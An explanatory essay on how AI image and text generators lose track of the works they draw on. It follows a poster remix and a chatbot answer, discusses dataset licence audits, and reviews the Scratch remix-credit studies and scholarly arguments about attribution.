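# How AI image and text generators lose the trail back to their sources, and how to keep it

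## What a source trail is and what it should answer

Provenance is the documented history of where a work came from and what people and software did to it. Museums and art dealers have long used the word for a painting's chain of owners. Computer scientists borrowed it, and a standard definition in their field comes from the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes the web's technical standards. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), the consortium's data model for provenance, describes every history in terms of entities (a file, a painting, an idea), activities that use or produce entities, and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible).

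PROV-DM allows an activity to use a thing without the result deriving from it. For example, if a painter mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas, the painter has used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. PROV-DM doesn't specify how to decide whether a derivation took place. This matters for AI generators because they take in material that may or may not affect the output.

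A source trail is the part of provenance that leads from an output back to the particular works it drew on. A remix history records the versions of a work that people made by reusing and changing it, and who made each one. An origin label only marks a file as made or altered with AI, sometimes naming the tool, and doesn't identify sources.

"Attribution" means different things in different fields. In PROV-DM it means ascribing a thing to an agent, such as a blog post to its author. In image forensics, "source attribution" means working out which generator made a picture, the subject of *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026). In language research, the same phrase means tracing a model's text back to evidence, as in the survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026). *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), from Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the open licences, defines attribution as giving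 appropriate credit. It helps to separate attribution from credit. Attribution is naming the source of a work, which a person or a system can do, and credit is acknowledgement that one person chooses to give another. By these definitions, a chatbot can attribute a sentence to a newspaper but cannot credit the reporter.

### How the generators work

A language model is a program built around a very large set of numbers, its parameters. During training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the parameters, a little at a time, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The texts do not stay inside as files. Creative Commons describes what remains as statistical patterns, and notes that a model does not go back to its training data afterwards. (Models do sometimes reproduce a training item exactly or almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation.)

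The model starts from the prompt, which is whatever the user typed plus any instructions the service adds. It calculates a likelihood for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). OpenAI explains on its help pages that the model then picks a token at random, weighted by those likelihoods. It adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Nothing in this loop records which training texts made a given token likely. Some chatbots also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents when the user asks a question and puts their text into the prompt.

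Most image generators are diffusion models, which now dominate audiovisual generation, according to MIT's *When AI art has no author*. In training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to estimate the noise so that the software can remove it. After training on enough pictures, the system can start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new image appears. The prompt steers every step, because the model has learned from the captions which shapes and colours go with which words. The starting noise comes from a seed, a number that the software usually picks at random. Using the same model, prompt, settings and seed again gives an identical or nearly identical image, but changing the seed gives a different one.

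A user can also supply a reference image. The software turns it into numbers, as it does with the prompt, and these pull the result towards the reference's style, subject or layout. A setting controls how strongly. To replace one region of a finished picture, the software adds fresh noise to that region and reruns the steps only there. Some image generators instead build a picture token by token, as a language model builds a sentence, but they take the same kinds of input. The prompt, reference images, seed, settings and model together form the generation recipe.

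A source trail has to treat the recipe and the training data differently. The provider's software handles the recipe during generation and can record it then. The model was trained on its source works months earlier, and by the time anyone types a prompt, only their combined effect on the parameters is left.

### Four questions about one output

Someone who asks where a generated picture or paragraph comes from may want to know which tool made it, what inputs it was generated from, which earlier versions it descends from, or which training works shaped it. Answering one of these questions usually does little to answer the others.

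#### Which tool made it?

Most public effort has gone into this question, and the usual answer is an origin label. OpenAI offers a public checking tool to help people answer "Was this generated with AI?" The sample response in *Content provenance*, OpenAI's developer guide to the same kind of check, includes the company that issued the credential, the model ("gpt-image") and the time of generation. The guide warns developers not to infer a prompt, an account or an individual creator from a result, or treat a detected signal as a complete history of the file. A signal also doesn't show how much of the work AI did. OpenAI says it is evidence that one of its tools processed the content, and the tool may only have edited something the user uploaded.

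Anthropic's *Check if content is made with Claude* has a similar limit. The checker shows whether the company's model, Claude, was involved in producing a file, such as a chart that a user downloaded, but not whether Claude was involved in creating the file's content. It also gives no information about the user.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI output in a form that software can detect. It also requires people and firms that publish deepfakes, or certain texts on matters of public interest, to label them. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission also offers three optional icons, none of which has a place for a source. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* describes a basic icon for AI involvement, one for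 fully generated content and one for content partly modified with AI.

Investigators can sometimes identify the tool that made an image or text even without a label. In *Could AI Trace and Explain the Origins of AI-Generated Images and Text?*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to sort outputs by the model that made them. On pictures from five diffusion generators, mixed with real photographs, three image classifiers reached overall scores of 0.84 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. On face-swapped pictures, the scores for individual tools fell to between 0.21 and 0.26, roughly what guessing among five options would give. On short text answers, overall scores were 0.45 to 0.59. The generators tested are now old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to newer ones. The pattern is still plausible, because a wholly generated picture contains far more evidence for a classifier than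 a small alteration or a few sentences. The compression and noise that images pick up on social platforms can also blur the differences between generators, according to *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*.

Knowing for certain which tool was used does not settle who the author is. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a trusted rendering service that marks a video it made from code a person wrote. The mark is good evidence that the service took part, but it gives no evidence about who wrote the code.

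#### What inputs went into this generation?

The generation recipe is the full record of how an output was made, and only the generating system is sure to have all of it. Gao and colleagues model production as a graph of steps, each of which takes inputs and produces an output. They define the full state of a production to include that graph, the inputs, the software environment, the random values drawn and every intermediate result. A viewer normally receives little more than the final result. A source trail doesn't need most of this information. The reference images and retrieved documents matter most because they are other people's works.

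#### Which earlier versions does it descend from?

This question about remix history is much older than AI. Moreau and Missier define a revision as a derivation that produces a revised version of some original. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has an open standard for signed records, called Content Credentials, that are attached to media files. In an example from C2PA's implementation guidance, a newspaper editor opens a photojournalist's picture and crops it. The new file's record links to the original photo as its parent and lists the crop as an edit. The same kind of record can include an AI edit.

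#### Which training works shaped it?

Even a perfect log of the generation is not enough to answer this question, so researchers have to estimate the answer afterwards, using methods called training data attribution. A truthful answer may be very long, or the influence may be spread so thinly across works that no single one deserves a mention. If a system names three sources, users may assume there were no others.

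### Ana's poster and Ben's remix

Ana needs a poster for a river festival. She prompts an image generator for a heron over a river at dusk with lanterns on the water, and uploads another artist's watercolour as a style reference. She likes the result except for a clumsy boat in one corner, so she marks that area and has the generator replace it with reeds. She typesets the title and date herself and publishes the poster. Ben finds it, opens it in a generator, prompts for a winter version with snow on the banks, and posts the result under his own name.

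A complete trail for Ben's picture would contain:

- Ana's opening generation: the model and its version, the time, the prompt, the seed and the settings. With these goes the watercolour, or a fingerprint of the file that allows a later match, along with its title, its artist, where Ana found it, and the fact that she used it for style and how strongly.
- Her repair of the corner: the picture she started from, the outline of the region, the new prompt and seed, and the model, which may be a different one.
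- Her typesetting, and the publication under her name.
- Ben's generation: the poster as he opened it, his own recipe, his name, and a link to Ana's record, so that a viewer can go on from the poster to the watercolour.
- The training works that shaped each of the three generations.

With only an origin label, the checker could return the same issuer for Ana's and Ben's files, perhaps the same model, and two different times, if both used OpenAI's tools and the signals survived. Neither result would include the watercolour or connect Ben's picture to Ana's. The EU icons would do no better. Ana probably has no duty to show one, because a painted heron would hardly pass for a real scene. If she wanted to show one anyway, neither icon would fit well. In the wording that PayTechLaw reproduces, the "fully AI-generated" icon is for content with no human-created elements or human editorial control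 "apart from prompting", but Ana set type by hand and steered the picture with a human's painting. The "partially AI-modified" icon is for existing human-made work, and her poster did not begin as one.

The software cannot record the whole trail by itself. It can log the watercolour's file, but unless that file carries its own record, only Ana can supply the artist's name, and she may get it wrong or leave it out. Signing the record does not fix this, because C2PA says its specifications cover only whether provenance data belongs to the file, is correctly formed and is free from tampering, not whether it is true.

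Suppose Ana tried two other paintings as references and threw those drafts away. A full working log would include those paintings, but like the unused paint, they don't belong in the poster's source trail, because the poster does not derive from them. Ben's case is harder. He never saw the watercolour, and if he had asked for a woodcut instead of a snow scene, very little of its look might have survived. The record can show that a chain of use runs from the watercolour to his picture, but Ben has to judge for himself whether enough of the watercolour remains to call his picture a derivation.

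### The chatbot's paragraph

A user asks a chatbot why herons have come back to a city's river. The software retrieves two web pages. One is a newspaper report with this year's nest count, and the other is a water authority page with the opening date of a new treatment works. The chatbot writes a short paragraph that gives the count, then the date, then names cleaner water as the reason for the herons' return. It adds that herons usually nest in colonies, which neither page mentions.

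A complete trail would include the user's question, the search the software ran, the two pages as they were when it fetched them, and the passages that reached the prompt. It would also record the model, its settings and any instructions from the service. It would link each claim to the passage that supports it, and mark the remark about colonies as coming from the training texts, not from either page. It would include an earlier version only if the user asks for a rewrite, in which case the earlier draft is the parent, as Ana's poster is for Ben.

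A generator could provide the parts that concern the two pages. Creative Commons describes how Claude splits retrieved material into chunks, each with its own identifier, and cites the chunks that support its claims. But linking to both pages after the sentence about cleaner water would mislead readers, because each page supports a related fact but not the claim itself.

The remark about colonies has no page to link to. The same fact probably appears in thousands of training texts, and Creative Commons cites this repetition as one reason it is hard to tell which text influenced an output. A developer could instead name whole datasets or the websites its software crawled. For a model trained on millions of sites, such a list would help other developers more than the person reading about herons. It also would not reliably identify authors, because one web page may contain an article by one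 person, comments by another and pictures by a third.

The water authority's page supports the opening date, so a citation to that page is correct. But the date may also have been in the model's training data, in which case the model might have given the same answer without the page. The Attributable to Identified Sources framework, an established test covered in *Tracing the Data Trail*, evaluates whether the cited document fully supports the claim, which is what a reader checking the fact needs to know. A publisher who wants to know whether its page affected the answer needs another test, which compares the answers with and without the page.

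## Finding where the trail is lost

A work passes through many hands before it influences a generated picture or paragraph, and information about its source can be lost at every handover. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the process into eight stages. People create works, and someone digitises them. Developers compile the files into training datasets, train a base model on them, and often fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. A company then deploys the model in a service, users generate outputs with it, and developers keep adjusting the model by having people rate what it produces.

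The three authors were writing about copyright, and wanted to show where companies and users make choices with legal consequences. Their breakdown also helps in finding lost records. It suggests that no single company may have the whole trail, because the firm that fine-tunes or deploys a model need not be the one that trained it. Most of the losses in a source trail happen in five steps: collection, training, prompt handling, generation and delivery.

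### Collection

An artist's website usually shows a painting with its title, the artist's name and perhaps a licence. These details are text on the page, outside the image file, so software that gathers training data can take the image without them. LAION-5B, the dataset behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, pairs web addresses with captions and has minimal information about rights, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Its compilers took the pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that doesn't filter for copyright status. Someone with the list can still look up an address and may find the artist, if the file remains online and the address leads to a page that names them.

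*Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes "datasets-of-datasets" that bundle hundreds of earlier collections. The developers who compile them often neglect or lose the original provenance because there is no standard structure for carrying it over.

Computer code is an exception. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, hosts an initiative that attaches author and licence information to code used for training language models. The search tool in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) could use the archive's permanent identifiers to link generated code to similar snippets in the training set. But no after-the-fact method, including this one, works if the developer keeps the training data secret.

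*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists what a developer should record at this step, including each source, how the developer collected it, its licence and restrictions, the rules for filtering and removing duplicates, and the dataset version used for training.

### Training

Even if the developer has kept all of this, training removes the link between a work and its effects. Each small adjustment to the parameters reduces the model's prediction error on one batch of items. In symbols:

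θ_new = θ_old − η × g(θ_old, batch)

Here θ stands for the parameters, g is the slope of the error (how the error changes as each parameter changes), and η is a small number that sets the step size. The software then repeats the calculation with the next batch, on the same parameters.

A single parameter might start training at 0.500. A batch with a heron photograph moves it to 0.503, then a batch of street signs moves it to 0.501, and a batch with a watercolour moves it to 0.502. The finished model keeps only the parameter's final value, 0.502, which many other sequences of pictures could also have produced.

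A log of every step would be of limited help, because g depends on θ_old and so the size of each step depends on all the batches before it. If the watercolour had come first, it would probably have moved the parameter by a different amount, so no fixed share of 0.502 belongs to it. Dai and Gifford (2026) conclude in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* that when a developer trains a whole model on all the items together, the only way to remove one item's influence completely is to retrain from scratch.

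### Prompt handling

The prompt that reaches an image model is often not the one the user typed. The service may add hidden instructions, and a language model may rewrite the request. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The request doesn't make clear which animal has the scarf, but the rewritten prompt puts it on the otter. It also adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is warm. OpenAI returns this text to the developer in a field labelled `revised_prompt`, but an app built on the service can ignore it.

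Other companies return less. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* covers Imagen, an image model whose rewriter is on by default. The service returns the rewritten prompt only if the original has fewer than 30 words, so users who write longer prompts can't see the rewritten versions. In the page's example, a user enters an 18-word prompt for a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat, painted in the style of Van Gogh, and requests two images. The software writes a separate prompt for each, the first about 130 words long. One puts the raccoon in a tuxedo and the other in a black jacket, so a log of the user's words would be incomplete for both images. Fixing the seed does not help either, because Imagen ignores it while the rewriter is on. Microsoft does not let customers turn off rewriting for DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model, but it does return the rewritten text.

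A prompt rewriter can also supply the facts in a picture. In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave image generators a picture of a card with a printed question and an empty answer box. The instruction was always to complete the task on the card, which ranged from copying a string of characters to answering a factual question. Without a rewriter, the open image-editing models scored 0%, even on copying. With one, Qwen-Image-2.1 scored 86.0% and FLUX.3-klein 83.4%. When the researchers deleted only the answer from the rewritten prompt, both models fell back to 0%, so the correct answers had come from the rewriter. An origin label that names only the image model would leave out the language model that supplied the answer.

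The same pattern appeared in SenseNova, which reasons in text before it draws. When its reasoning contained the right answer, the picture was correct 99% of the time, compared with 10% when it didn't. These tests involved written answers, and in a landscape the rewriter's contribution is probably closer to the raccoon's tuxedo. Chu and colleagues could not run the comparison on GPT-Image-2.5 or Gemini-3-Pro-Image because users cannot switch off rewriting in those systems.

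### Generation and delivery

During generation, the service handles material that few viewers ever see. According to *Nano Banana image generation*, Google's developer guide to its Gemini image models, a request can include up to 14 reference images, and the model can make up to two interim images to test the composition. Developers can retrieve the interim images but don't have to keep them.

A draft belongs in the source trail only if the user went on to edit it. The service often already has the link between the draft and the edited version. For example, OpenAI lets a developer continue from an earlier picture by sending its identifier, so the software can connect the two versions. However, the picture the user downloads does not have to include that link.

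Whether people can trace a generated image back to its sources can depend on the product's terms. When a Gemini model finds pictures through Google's image search and uses them as visual references, the response includes the address of the page each one came from. Google requires the app to link to that page, not just to the image file. If the app displays the source picture, users must be able to reach its page with a single click. Google's guide sets no such requirement for a picture that the user uploads, although the model can use it in much the same way. For ordinary web search, the response lists only the top three sources behind the image.

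At delivery, the user receives a flat image file or a block of text. Some of the information lost at this step can't be recovered from the file alone. Gao and colleagues point out that two different graphics descriptions can produce the same pixels. For example, a design file with the title as editable text and another with the title as a painted shape could export to identical images. If *N* equally likely descriptions produce the same picture, a person who has only the picture will guess the right one only one time in *N*. Text loses its links when a reader pastes an answer somewhere that accepts only plain text. Even if the service attaches a full record to the file, a social platform may strip it out.

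### How copying systems keep the original in view

Programmers use version control, which stores the successive versions of a project. In Git, the most common system, every saved version includes the author's name, a date and the identifier of the version before it. If someone merges two lines of work, the result lists both parent versions. Git records this history automatically because it needs the identifiers to put the versions in order. Scratch, a programming site for children, links remixes to their originals in a similar way.

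Sampling in music has no such built-in record. A producer may copy a few seconds of drums from an old recording, speed them up, and tell nobody. But the sample still comes from one particular recording, and a listener who finds that recording can compare the two. Similarly, if a programmer pastes in someone else's code without saying so, the matching lines are evidence of the copying.

A generator works like a music sampler when it uses a reference image or a retrieved web page, because a specific file goes in and the software could log it. With training, there is usually no part of the output that can be compared with an original. Memorisation is the exception, because a nearly exact copy can be compared with its source, as a drum sample can.

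### Which losses a better log would prevent

If a developer recorded everything, from the first web page to the last click, and never deleted any of it, the only part of the trail still missing would be how much each training work contributed to a given output. This is a blending loss. It results from how training works, and nobody can undo it by reading the finished model. All the other losses described so far are record-keeping losses, which come from decisions about what to store or pass on. A company could reverse those decisions without changing how its model works.

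Reversing a decision to discard records only helps from then on. A service that starts saving seeds today cannot restore last year's, and a developer who threw away the web addresses of collected data cannot get them back from the model and would have to search the web again. Some of these decisions also have good reasons behind them, since prompts can be private and storage costs money.

Here is how the losses might fall in the two running examples, Ana's festival poster and the chatbot's paragraph about herons:

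| Step | Ana's poster | The chatbot's paragraph | Kind of loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Artists' names and licences for the training pictures | Bylines and licences for the training texts | Record-keeping |
| Training | How much each picture shaped the heron and the lanterns | Which texts lie behind the remark about colonies | Blending |
| Prompt handling | Wording that a rewriter added, such as mist or a colour scheme | The service's own instructions and the search query the software wrote | Record-keeping |
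| Generation | Seeds, strength of the style reference, the watercolour file, the outline of the repaired corner | Passages that reached the prompt but got no citation | Record-keeping |
| Delivery | The first version with the boat, and the separate layers for title and picture | Links to the two web pages, if the user pastes the answer as plain text | Record-keeping |

### What audits of training datasets found

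Researchers have several times measured one of these losses, the missing licences and notices at the collection step. The first large count came from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of legal and machine-learning researchers. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. On GitHub, where programmers share code, and Hugging Face, where developers share datasets and models, more than 70% of the licences were "unspecified". When Hugging Face did list a licence, its use category differed from that of the dataset author's own licence 66% of the time, and was often more permissive.

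The team then searched the papers and code repositories behind each dataset, and cut the share with no specified licence from over 72% to 30%. So in many cases the author had chosen a licence, but it had become separated from the data.

A follow-up audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Only 25% had non-commercial licences, but in each of the three media, more than 80% of the content came from sources with restrictions that the datasets did not document.

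Two audits from 2026 went further along the supply chain, from datasets to the models trained on them and then to the applications that use the models. In February, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined datasets and models with permissive licences. These allow almost any reuse as long as people pass on the licence text and the copyright notice. The researchers found that:

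- 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the licence text.
- Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications.
- Where a dataset did have both, only 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice.

For comparison, earlier research found incomplete licences in 7.3% to 14.91% of packages in three large software repositories. Tools for ordinary software read a project's list of dependencies and flag conflicting licences, but no comparable tool tracks a dataset into a model and then into an application.

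Of these figures, the one for the notice comes closest to measuring lost authorship, but it understates the loss. The notice often names whoever compiled the dataset, so the people who wrote the texts or painted the pictures may go unnamed even when a model keeps it.

The newest audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026), is larger. It traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, and 62.3% of them included at least one item with no declared licence. ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled pictures, has no declared licence, yet 208 of the 243 models trained on it have one. The 243 models reach 1,709 applications. The top tenth of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its data did not have.

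Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of chains. Share-alike licences, which require derived works to keep the same terms, survived in 4.7%, and no licence with real obligations reached 7%. Of the 4,849 chains starting from the Wikipedia dataset, 86 kept both of its licence types through to the application. Most of the loss happened between dataset and model, so a developer who checks only the model's licence will usually miss it.

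The July team's figures come from comparing labels, and a missing label doesn't prove a breach, because US courts decide case by case whether training on protected works is fair use. The audit could also include only models that declare their training datasets, which are 7.1% of those on Hugging Face. The researchers don't know whether these models handle licences better or worse than the rest.

Many commercial generators cannot be audited this way because their makers don't publish the training data. In the tables of *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), 43 of the 105 rows give only a code meaning undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data. Language model developers who do disclose something often give the size of the corpus, but *What Carries Forward* (2026) notes that size does not establish where the contents came from. The paper also asks developers to state which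 documentation a new model inherits from an older one, so readers can tell whether an earlier description still applies.

### Do models erase provenance "by design"?

In *Where Provenance Ends, Knowledge Decays*, the information architect Talisman argues that language models strip provenance from knowledge "systematically, architecturally and by design". Talisman divides a chatbot's knowledge into two layers. The retrieval layer can point to web pages. The trained parameters, which hold most of the knowledge, are a "provenance-free zone" because no information about sources survives training. Citations from retrieval therefore show where the software looked, but not where the rest of the answer came from.

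This claim is right for the parameters of an ordinary model, and the chatbot's remark about colonies is an example. It is weaker for the rest of the pipeline. Model architecture didn't require dataset compilers to drop licences, and the Data Provenance team recovered many of them by patient searching. OLMo, an open language model, comes with detailed documentation of its training corpus and filtering. A company can also save seeds, reference images and rewritten prompts without changing the model.

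"By design" can also mean that someone intended the loss. Models are trained to make good predictions, and losing the sources is a side effect. Secrecy about the data is more deliberate. Mahari and colleagues blame the lack of acknowledgement partly on the work of attributing data at such a scale, and partly on growing scrutiny of copyright.

The blending loss comes from the standard way to build a model, but other designs exist. Dai and Gifford built an image generator out of separate components and trained each one on a different subset of the pictures. To remove a picture's influence, they delete the components trained on it, with no retraining. They report that the generator performs similarly to a standard diffusion model. A developer could use such a model to check whether an output depends on a particular source. The model still would not attach names to outputs, and with a large training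 set the check would often show that no single picture made much difference (attribution decay). *DebugLM* (2026) pursues traceable training data for language models. How much of the lost trail a different design would recover is still an open question.

Prompt rewriting, by contrast, may stop leaving a record that companies could keep. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026), the rewriter is a separate language model whose text replaces the user's prompt, so a service can store that text. As its title indicates, the paper aims to build the same improvement into the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image model. A generator of that type would have no rewritten prompt to save, so its log could contain at most the user's own words and the exact version of the encoder.

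## Deciding what the trail is for

A service has good reasons not to record everything, so anyone who builds a source trail has to choose what goes into it. That choice depends on what people will use the trail for. They mostly want to credit the makers of earlier works, check claims, learn how someone made a work and build on it, or settle who is responsible and who should be paid.

### What each purpose needs

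Crediting someone requires putting their name where the audience will see it, in a list short enough to read. It requires almost no technical detail, since the artist of Ana's watercolour gains nothing if viewers know the random seed.

To check a claim, a reader needs a link to the passage that supports it and a copy of the page as it was when the software fetched it. Radu and Rocher (2026) argue in *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* that citations also place a claim within existing research and let other people scrutinise it, in addition to assigning credit.

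A trail can serve readers who check claims and still fail the people who deserve credit. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used about 14,000 logged conversations with search-enabled models to study the gap between the relevant pages a model reads and the pages it cites. If the cited pages support every sentence, the reader loses nothing, but the publishers of the uncited pages lose credit and probably some visitors. Citations written by language models also lean towards older and highly cited work, according to *Citing Less Critically* (2026), which used papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology. A famous paper may be cited correctly while a less known author who deserved the credit more gets none. The models also cite fewer papers that disagree with the claim, which makes the claim harder to check.

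Someone who wants to learn from a work, or continue it, needs the generation recipe, the earlier drafts and, ideally, parts they can still edit. The makers' names matter less. A researcher commenting on 4gravitons' *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025), a blog post about citation in science, prefers to cite clear review articles over original papers because the reviews help readers more. Another commenter quotes Leibniz, who wanted people to know the true origins of inventions, both to give everyone their due and to teach the art of discovery.

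Deciding who is responsible requires evidence that will hold up in a dispute, such as a signed record of who did each step and when, though the public may never need to see it. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) notes that when AI helps to solve a problem, the party responsible for errors may not be the one who gets credit for insights. Payment is harder still because it requires amounts, which are only estimates for works used in training.

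In the two running examples, the purposes call for different records:

| Purpose | Ana's poster | The chatbot's heron paragraph | What this purpose can do without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crediting makers | The watercolour artist's name, next to the poster | The newspaper's name, and the reporter's if the page gives it | Seeds, settings and prompts |
| Checking claims | The festival's own page, to confirm the date | The supporting passage for each claim | Whether the page influenced the answer |
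| Learning and building on the work | Prompts, strength of the style reference, the repaired region, separate layers | The search query and the pages the software read | Proof of anyone's identity |
| Responsibility or payment | A signed record that Ana chose the watercolour, and the licence it had | A log of the pages fetched and the passages used | Display to the public |

### What happened when Scratch named the sources

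The best evidence on whether automatically naming a source works as a way to give credit comes from Scratch, a site where children publish games and animations. Users can download any project, change it and publish the result. Every project's licence allows this, and the site's administrators encourage it.

Many children objected anyway. Hill, Monroy-Hernández and Olson studied 3,742 remixes that the original creator had seen (*Responses to remixing on a social media sharing website*, 2010). The creator left a positive comment on 21% of them, and accused the remixer of plagiarism or hinted at it on 22%. Creators of complicated projects were more likely to complain.

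The administrators came to believe much of the anger was about missing acknowledgement. Six weeks after the site's public launch in 2007, partly at users' suggestion, they added an automatic line under every remix linking to the original project and its author. Two days later they added a list of remixes to each original project.

In *Computers Can't Give Credit*, Monroy-Hernández, Hill and colleagues (2011) compared reactions in the six weeks before and after this change. Users shared 2,543 remixes, and the original authors looked at 932 of them. Two coders who did not know the hypotheses classified each author's response as positive, neutral, negative or silent. They recorded accusations of plagiarism separately, and the researchers counted these as negative unless the comment was also positive.

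The automatic line made no detectable difference. If it had no effect, chance would still produce differences at least this large about 27% of the time (p = 0.27). After the change, slightly more authors stayed silent, and both praise and complaints became a little rarer.

The researchers then divided the same 932 remixes by whether the remixer had personally written a credit in the project's description, which 276 of them had. Here the difference was large:

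- Positive reactions rose from 16% without a personal credit to 31% with one.
- Negative reactions barely changed, at 16% and 14%.
- Silence fell from 62% to 49%.

If credit were unrelated to reactions, differences this large would occur less than one time in a thousand. Among the 388 authors who left a comment, the positive share rose from 42% to 61%, and the negative share fell from 41% to 27%.

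Remixers wrote their own credits about as often after the change (27%) as before it (31%), so most who had the habit did not treat the automatic line as a replacement. The original authors did not either. One left a comment telling a remixer to give credit even though the site already displayed the author's name under the remix.

To find out why, the researchers interviewed twelve children and teenagers, nine of whom used Scratch, for an hour each. They showed the participants nine invented remixes, which varied in how close they were to the original and in whether the site, the remixer or both named the source. Most preferred credit from a person, because it showed that the remixer had cared enough to write it. Jon, aged nine (the names are pseudonyms), dismissed the site's automatic credit because "it always says that". Susie, aged ten, pointed out that a person can also say thank you.

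They still wanted the automatic line. Nicole liked it because it linked to the original and served as a backup if the remixer forgot to give credit. Paul also wanted both the line and credit from the remixer, since people forget, but he thought a template that many people remix needed no credit. When asked how they would settle a dispute, Susie and Charles suggested that administrators could edit the remixer's notes to add the credit, which would lead readers to believe the remixer had written it.

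The evidence has clear limits. The data are from 2007, when the site was a few months old and most of its users were children between 8 and 17. Remixers chose whether to give personal credit, and those who did may also have been politer or made more interesting changes. The pattern held when the researchers adjusted for age, gender and project complexity, but they still call the results tentative. The before-and-after comparison can't rule out a small effect of the automatic line, and the line may have discouraged some users from posting exact copies. An illustrator who lives off commissions might also care more than a ten-year-old about a working link, because it brings in customers.

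Even so, the two kinds of acknowledgement seem to serve different purposes. The automatic line reliably links to the original without depending on anyone's memory. With a personal credit, the maker learns that someone noticed their work and chose to say so. Monroy-Hernández and colleagues suggest combining the two by having the software work out whose work a remix probably drew on and prompt the user to write a credit.

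Ana's image generator could do this too. It would log the watercolour file automatically, since she might forget to. When she exports the poster, it would show her the file and ask who painted it and whether she wants to add a credit. It should not write "with thanks to" and publish that under her name, because that would repeat Susie and Charles's mistake. The chatbot's trail would be nearly all automatic, because no person chose the two web pages. The user can still add a personal credit when they reuse the paragraph.

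### The provenance problem

On Scratch, the remixer at least knew whose project they had opened. *The Provenance Problem* (Earp, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is about makers whom the user has no way to credit. In its example, a scholar gives a chatbot fragments of an argument and gets back a polished paragraph that closely follows the ideas of an obscure article, Smith (1975), which was in the model's training data. The chatbot doesn't mention Smith, and the scholar, who has never heard of her, lightly edits the paragraph and publishes it in an essay.

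The scholar has not plagiarised in the usual sense, because there was no intent to deceive and no known source to cite. But Earp and colleagues argue that plagiarism involves two wrongs: one person gets credit they did not earn, and another is denied credit they did. If the scholar discloses the prompts, the raw output and every edit, that deals with the unearned credit, but Smith still goes unnamed. Full disclosure also has drawbacks. A day's work can involve hundreds of prompts, some of them private, and people may think less freely if they expect others to read them all.

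Readers can also miss corrections. Suppose that García found an error in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller fixed it in 1981. A reader who doesn't know that the argument is Smith's has no reason to look for either paper, and may repeat the error.

How much blame the scholar deserves depends on how Smith's ideas reached the paragraph. If the scholar uploaded Smith's article and didn't read it properly, this is ordinary carelessness. If the chatbot retrieved the article, a link was available, and someone can fix the failure to cite it. The new problem arises when the ideas come only from the model's parameters.

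Something similar can happen without AI. A senior colleague might have read Smith decades ago, forgotten where the idea came from and passed it on in conversation. Earp and colleagues accept this comparison but argue that chatbots make the problem far more common, and that a colleague can take some of the blame, whereas blaming a language model makes little sense. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm with no obvious person to hold responsible.

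Their case depends on Smith's article having helped to produce the paragraph, and they admit that this is uncertain. The Bible appears many times in training data, so it almost certainly influenced an output that resembles it. A well-known paper in a small field probably contributed to an output that repeats its main idea. For one obscure article, the resemblance may be a coincidence. If the model would have written much the same paragraph without Smith's article, she is in the same position as any scholar whose idea someone else reached independently. Attribution decay suggests that this will often be the case with very large training sets, although a single text probably matters most when no other text contains the idea.

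*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) makes the stronger claim that automated plagiarism is probably present in much of the recent scientific literature. It infers this from how widely researchers use language models and how poorly the models attribute ideas, so it does not establish how many real Smiths there are.

### Do human authors know their sources?

Berry (2025), a critic of this argument, replies in *Provenance Anxiety* that scholars have never been able to name everything that shaped them. Their ideas come from half-remembered reading, lectures and conversations, and a complete bibliography for one article would be longer than the article. On this view, the demand for full attribution rests on a romantic picture of the author as the sole origin of a work. Berry draws on Roland Barthes, who described a text as a tissue of citations, and Michel Foucault, who argued that societies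 use the idea of the author to organise writing and to assign ownership and responsibility. If so, language models only make visible how writing has always worked.

Berry also asks why scholars should have to declare chatbots but not spell-checkers, reference managers or search engines, all of which influence what they write. A reasonable answer is that a spell-checker doesn't supply other people's arguments, and a search engine does but shows the page they are on.

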